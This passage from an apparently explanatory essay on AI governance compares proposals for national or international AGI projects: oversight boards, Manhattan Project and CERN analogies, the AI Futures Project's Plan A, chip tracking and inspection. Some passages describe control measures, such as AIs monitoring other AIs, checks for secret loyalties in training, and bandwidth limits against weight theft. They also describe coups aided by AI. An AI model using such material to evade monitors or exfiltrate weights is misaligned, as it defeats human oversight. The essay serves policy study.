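The board's legal authority wouldn't be enough to stop a president who wanted the project to go faster. A president could appoint compliant members, keep information secret or defy the board before the courts could rule. Auditors are vulnerable too. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general at once. Congress could cut the project's budget, but it would hesitate once the armed forces depended on the project's models.

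A system like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel reviews a safety objection and the employee can appeal, would give dissenters some protection. A representative could speak for employees who wanted to stay anonymous. Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but that may be hard to prove when experts dispute the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a reasonable belief should be enough.

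These safeguards all work best while the project still needs things it doesn't control. For example, a law could require the board to approve each new training run before the project receives the chips for it. Once the project had enough chips and could replace most of its staff with AI, the board would have little left to withhold. A plan to stop a coup with military force would also fail if the armed forces already relied on the project's AI.

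### What the historical models teach

The Manhattan Project shows that advice can achieve little when the advisers have no power to stop anything. Four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but they weren't full members and their advice wasn't binding. Other scientists on the project petitioned unsuccessfully against using the bomb on Japan. The project had begun partly out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first, yet it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

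The Manhattan Project's leaders overestimated Germany's progress, which made them more willing to take risks. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a separate organisation track China's progress in AI, so that the people building the models can't exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which involved about 130,000 people, as evidence that a large project can protect itself. The project was kept secret from the public, but the Soviet Union learned details of the bomb's design from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on it. An AI project would also have to guard against spies, and one who copied the weights would have the finished product instead of instructions for building it.

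CERN is a more peaceful model, but its members also have an easier time cooperating. Nobody can steal its 27-kilometre particle accelerator, and its discoveries seldom have immediate commercial or military value, so members have little reason to fight over them. Forethought prefers Intelsat as a model because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses. But a communications satellite couldn't help one member overpower the others, so Intelsat never had to guard against that, which would be the hardest problem for an AGI project.

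### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040*, a plan that slows AI down without merging the companies that build it. In its scenario, which *AI 2040* calls a recommendation, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The group had become famous a year earlier for *AI 2027*, a forecast with two endings. In the slowdown ending, the US government uses the Defense Production Act to take computing power from the trailing companies and give it to the leading one. A small committee controls the merged project, which uses its larger lead to make its AI safer. Humanity survives as a result, but a few people end up with enormous power. Plan A would instead keep several companies in several countries near the frontier. Because Plan A is a recommendation rather than a forecast, the contrast doesn't prove that the group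 changed its mind about mergers.

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how the slowdown would work. The United States and China would jointly control sales of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres big enough to use as much electricity as a power station produces. By the plan's estimate, they could find 98.5% of existing chips. They would move the chips they found to licensed data centres, where each country could inspect the other's work.

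Existing companies would continue to train and sell models under a capability limit that both countries raised together. In the mid-2030s, capability would stop rising at about the level of the most brilliant people. Vast numbers of these AIs would then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while AIs from other companies and countries monitored them. Nobody would build superintelligence until they had solved alignment.

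Companies would also have to publish their research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Axios' *First look* that developers should be open about "everything but the model weights". A company that found a better algorithm would have to share it, so it would gain little by rushing to find one. Outsiders could check its safety claims and look for signs of a secret loyalty in how it trained its models. Plan A is therefore meant to make failures rarer as a merger would, by reducing racing and increasing scrutiny, but without leaving everyone dependent on one developer.

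Publication could make failures more alike. If all companies copied the best published method, they would also copy its hidden flaws. If a limit were set too high, every company would share that mistake. But publication would also help outsiders find such mistakes, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

To prevent theft, the plan would limit outgoing data from research sites to about one megabyte per second. According to Astral Codex Ten, copying a model's weights out over the network would then take decades, but a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each could be copied in under 12 days at that speed. The longer estimate must assume much larger models or a thief who can use only a tiny part of the connection. Everything sent out would also go into a public record, which gives people a chance to notice a theft.

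### Objections to Plan A

Publishing research could help people outside the agreement. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement worried that researchers would discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Inspecting giant data centres would then achieve little. The commenter proposed letting only people with security clearances learn about advanced AI research and making it a serious crime to pass it on.

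The plan's designers roughly estimate that 67% of new algorithmic advances would leak under full publication, 47% if researchers worked inside a secure site but could go home, and 14% if they couldn't leave or communicate. They still favour publication because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Kokotajlo also replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases. Another reader noted that if only American and Chinese officials knew of a very efficient algorithm, either government could secretly run it.

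Other critics would slow AI down in other ways. One reader preferred tightly limiting the supply of chips, which might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, over building many new data centres while trying to slow algorithmic progress. Others want a halt of more than 25 years. One AI Futures Project author said a long halt might even be better than Plan A.

Publication has support from outside the group. *total research transparency would be nice*, whose author had recently spent months informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI, argues that publication would radically simplify writing and enforcing rules. Even a critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, welcomes the plan's aim of narrowing the gap between the models developers use internally and those they release. A smaller gap would give a developer's leaders less of an advantage in a coup.

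The plan's biggest weakness is political. The scenario assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they normally would. Agreements also break down. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. By the plan's own estimate, a secret project using the remaining 1.5% of chips could gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade, which limits how long the plan can work.

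### Inspection before joint development

Belfield's and MacAskill's proposed projects would both start with the United States and its allies. China could buy into MacAskill's project later, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase of the partnership. Until then, China might see either project as an attempt to dominate it. *The Hopium Wars* argues against a similar strategy, in which democracies join forces to gain a clear lead in AI. It warns that "the only winners will be machines" if the United States races China to AGI.

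Countries could begin by inspecting one another's work instead of sharing it. Belfield also proposes an international agency that would check whether countries regulate frontier AI properly, along with an agreement to sell advanced chips only to those that pass. The chip agreement could be easier to enforce than similar rules for nuclear technology, because many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each sensitive nuclear good that suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

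Checking how countries use their chips would be harder. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a forbidden training run leaves no physical trace that distinguishes it from permitted work. Belfield describes one possible method, in which inspectors send coded queries to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run.

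Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that engineers could build convincing prototypes of chips that enforce international rules in about 18 months of concentrated work. Rivals have a reason to develop such tools together, because neither will trust equipment that only the other side has examined. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways of measuring underground nuclear explosions, although their countries were still nuclear adversaries.

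The history of nuclear power suggests that governments accept inspectors more readily than shared ownership. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, much as MAGIC would control advanced AI. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal. In 1957 countries created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but leaves them under national control. Inspection didn't stop several more countries from building nuclear weapons, so an AI agency would need to detect violations faster and be able to punish them.

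Almost every joint project would need inspectors. MAGIC's ban, the Intelsat plan's permits and Plan A's capability limit all depend on someone finding undeclared training runs. A government that started with inspection could still join a shared project later. If it merged its developers first and the inspections then failed, it would have to rebuild the competing developers while another country's secret project moved ahead.
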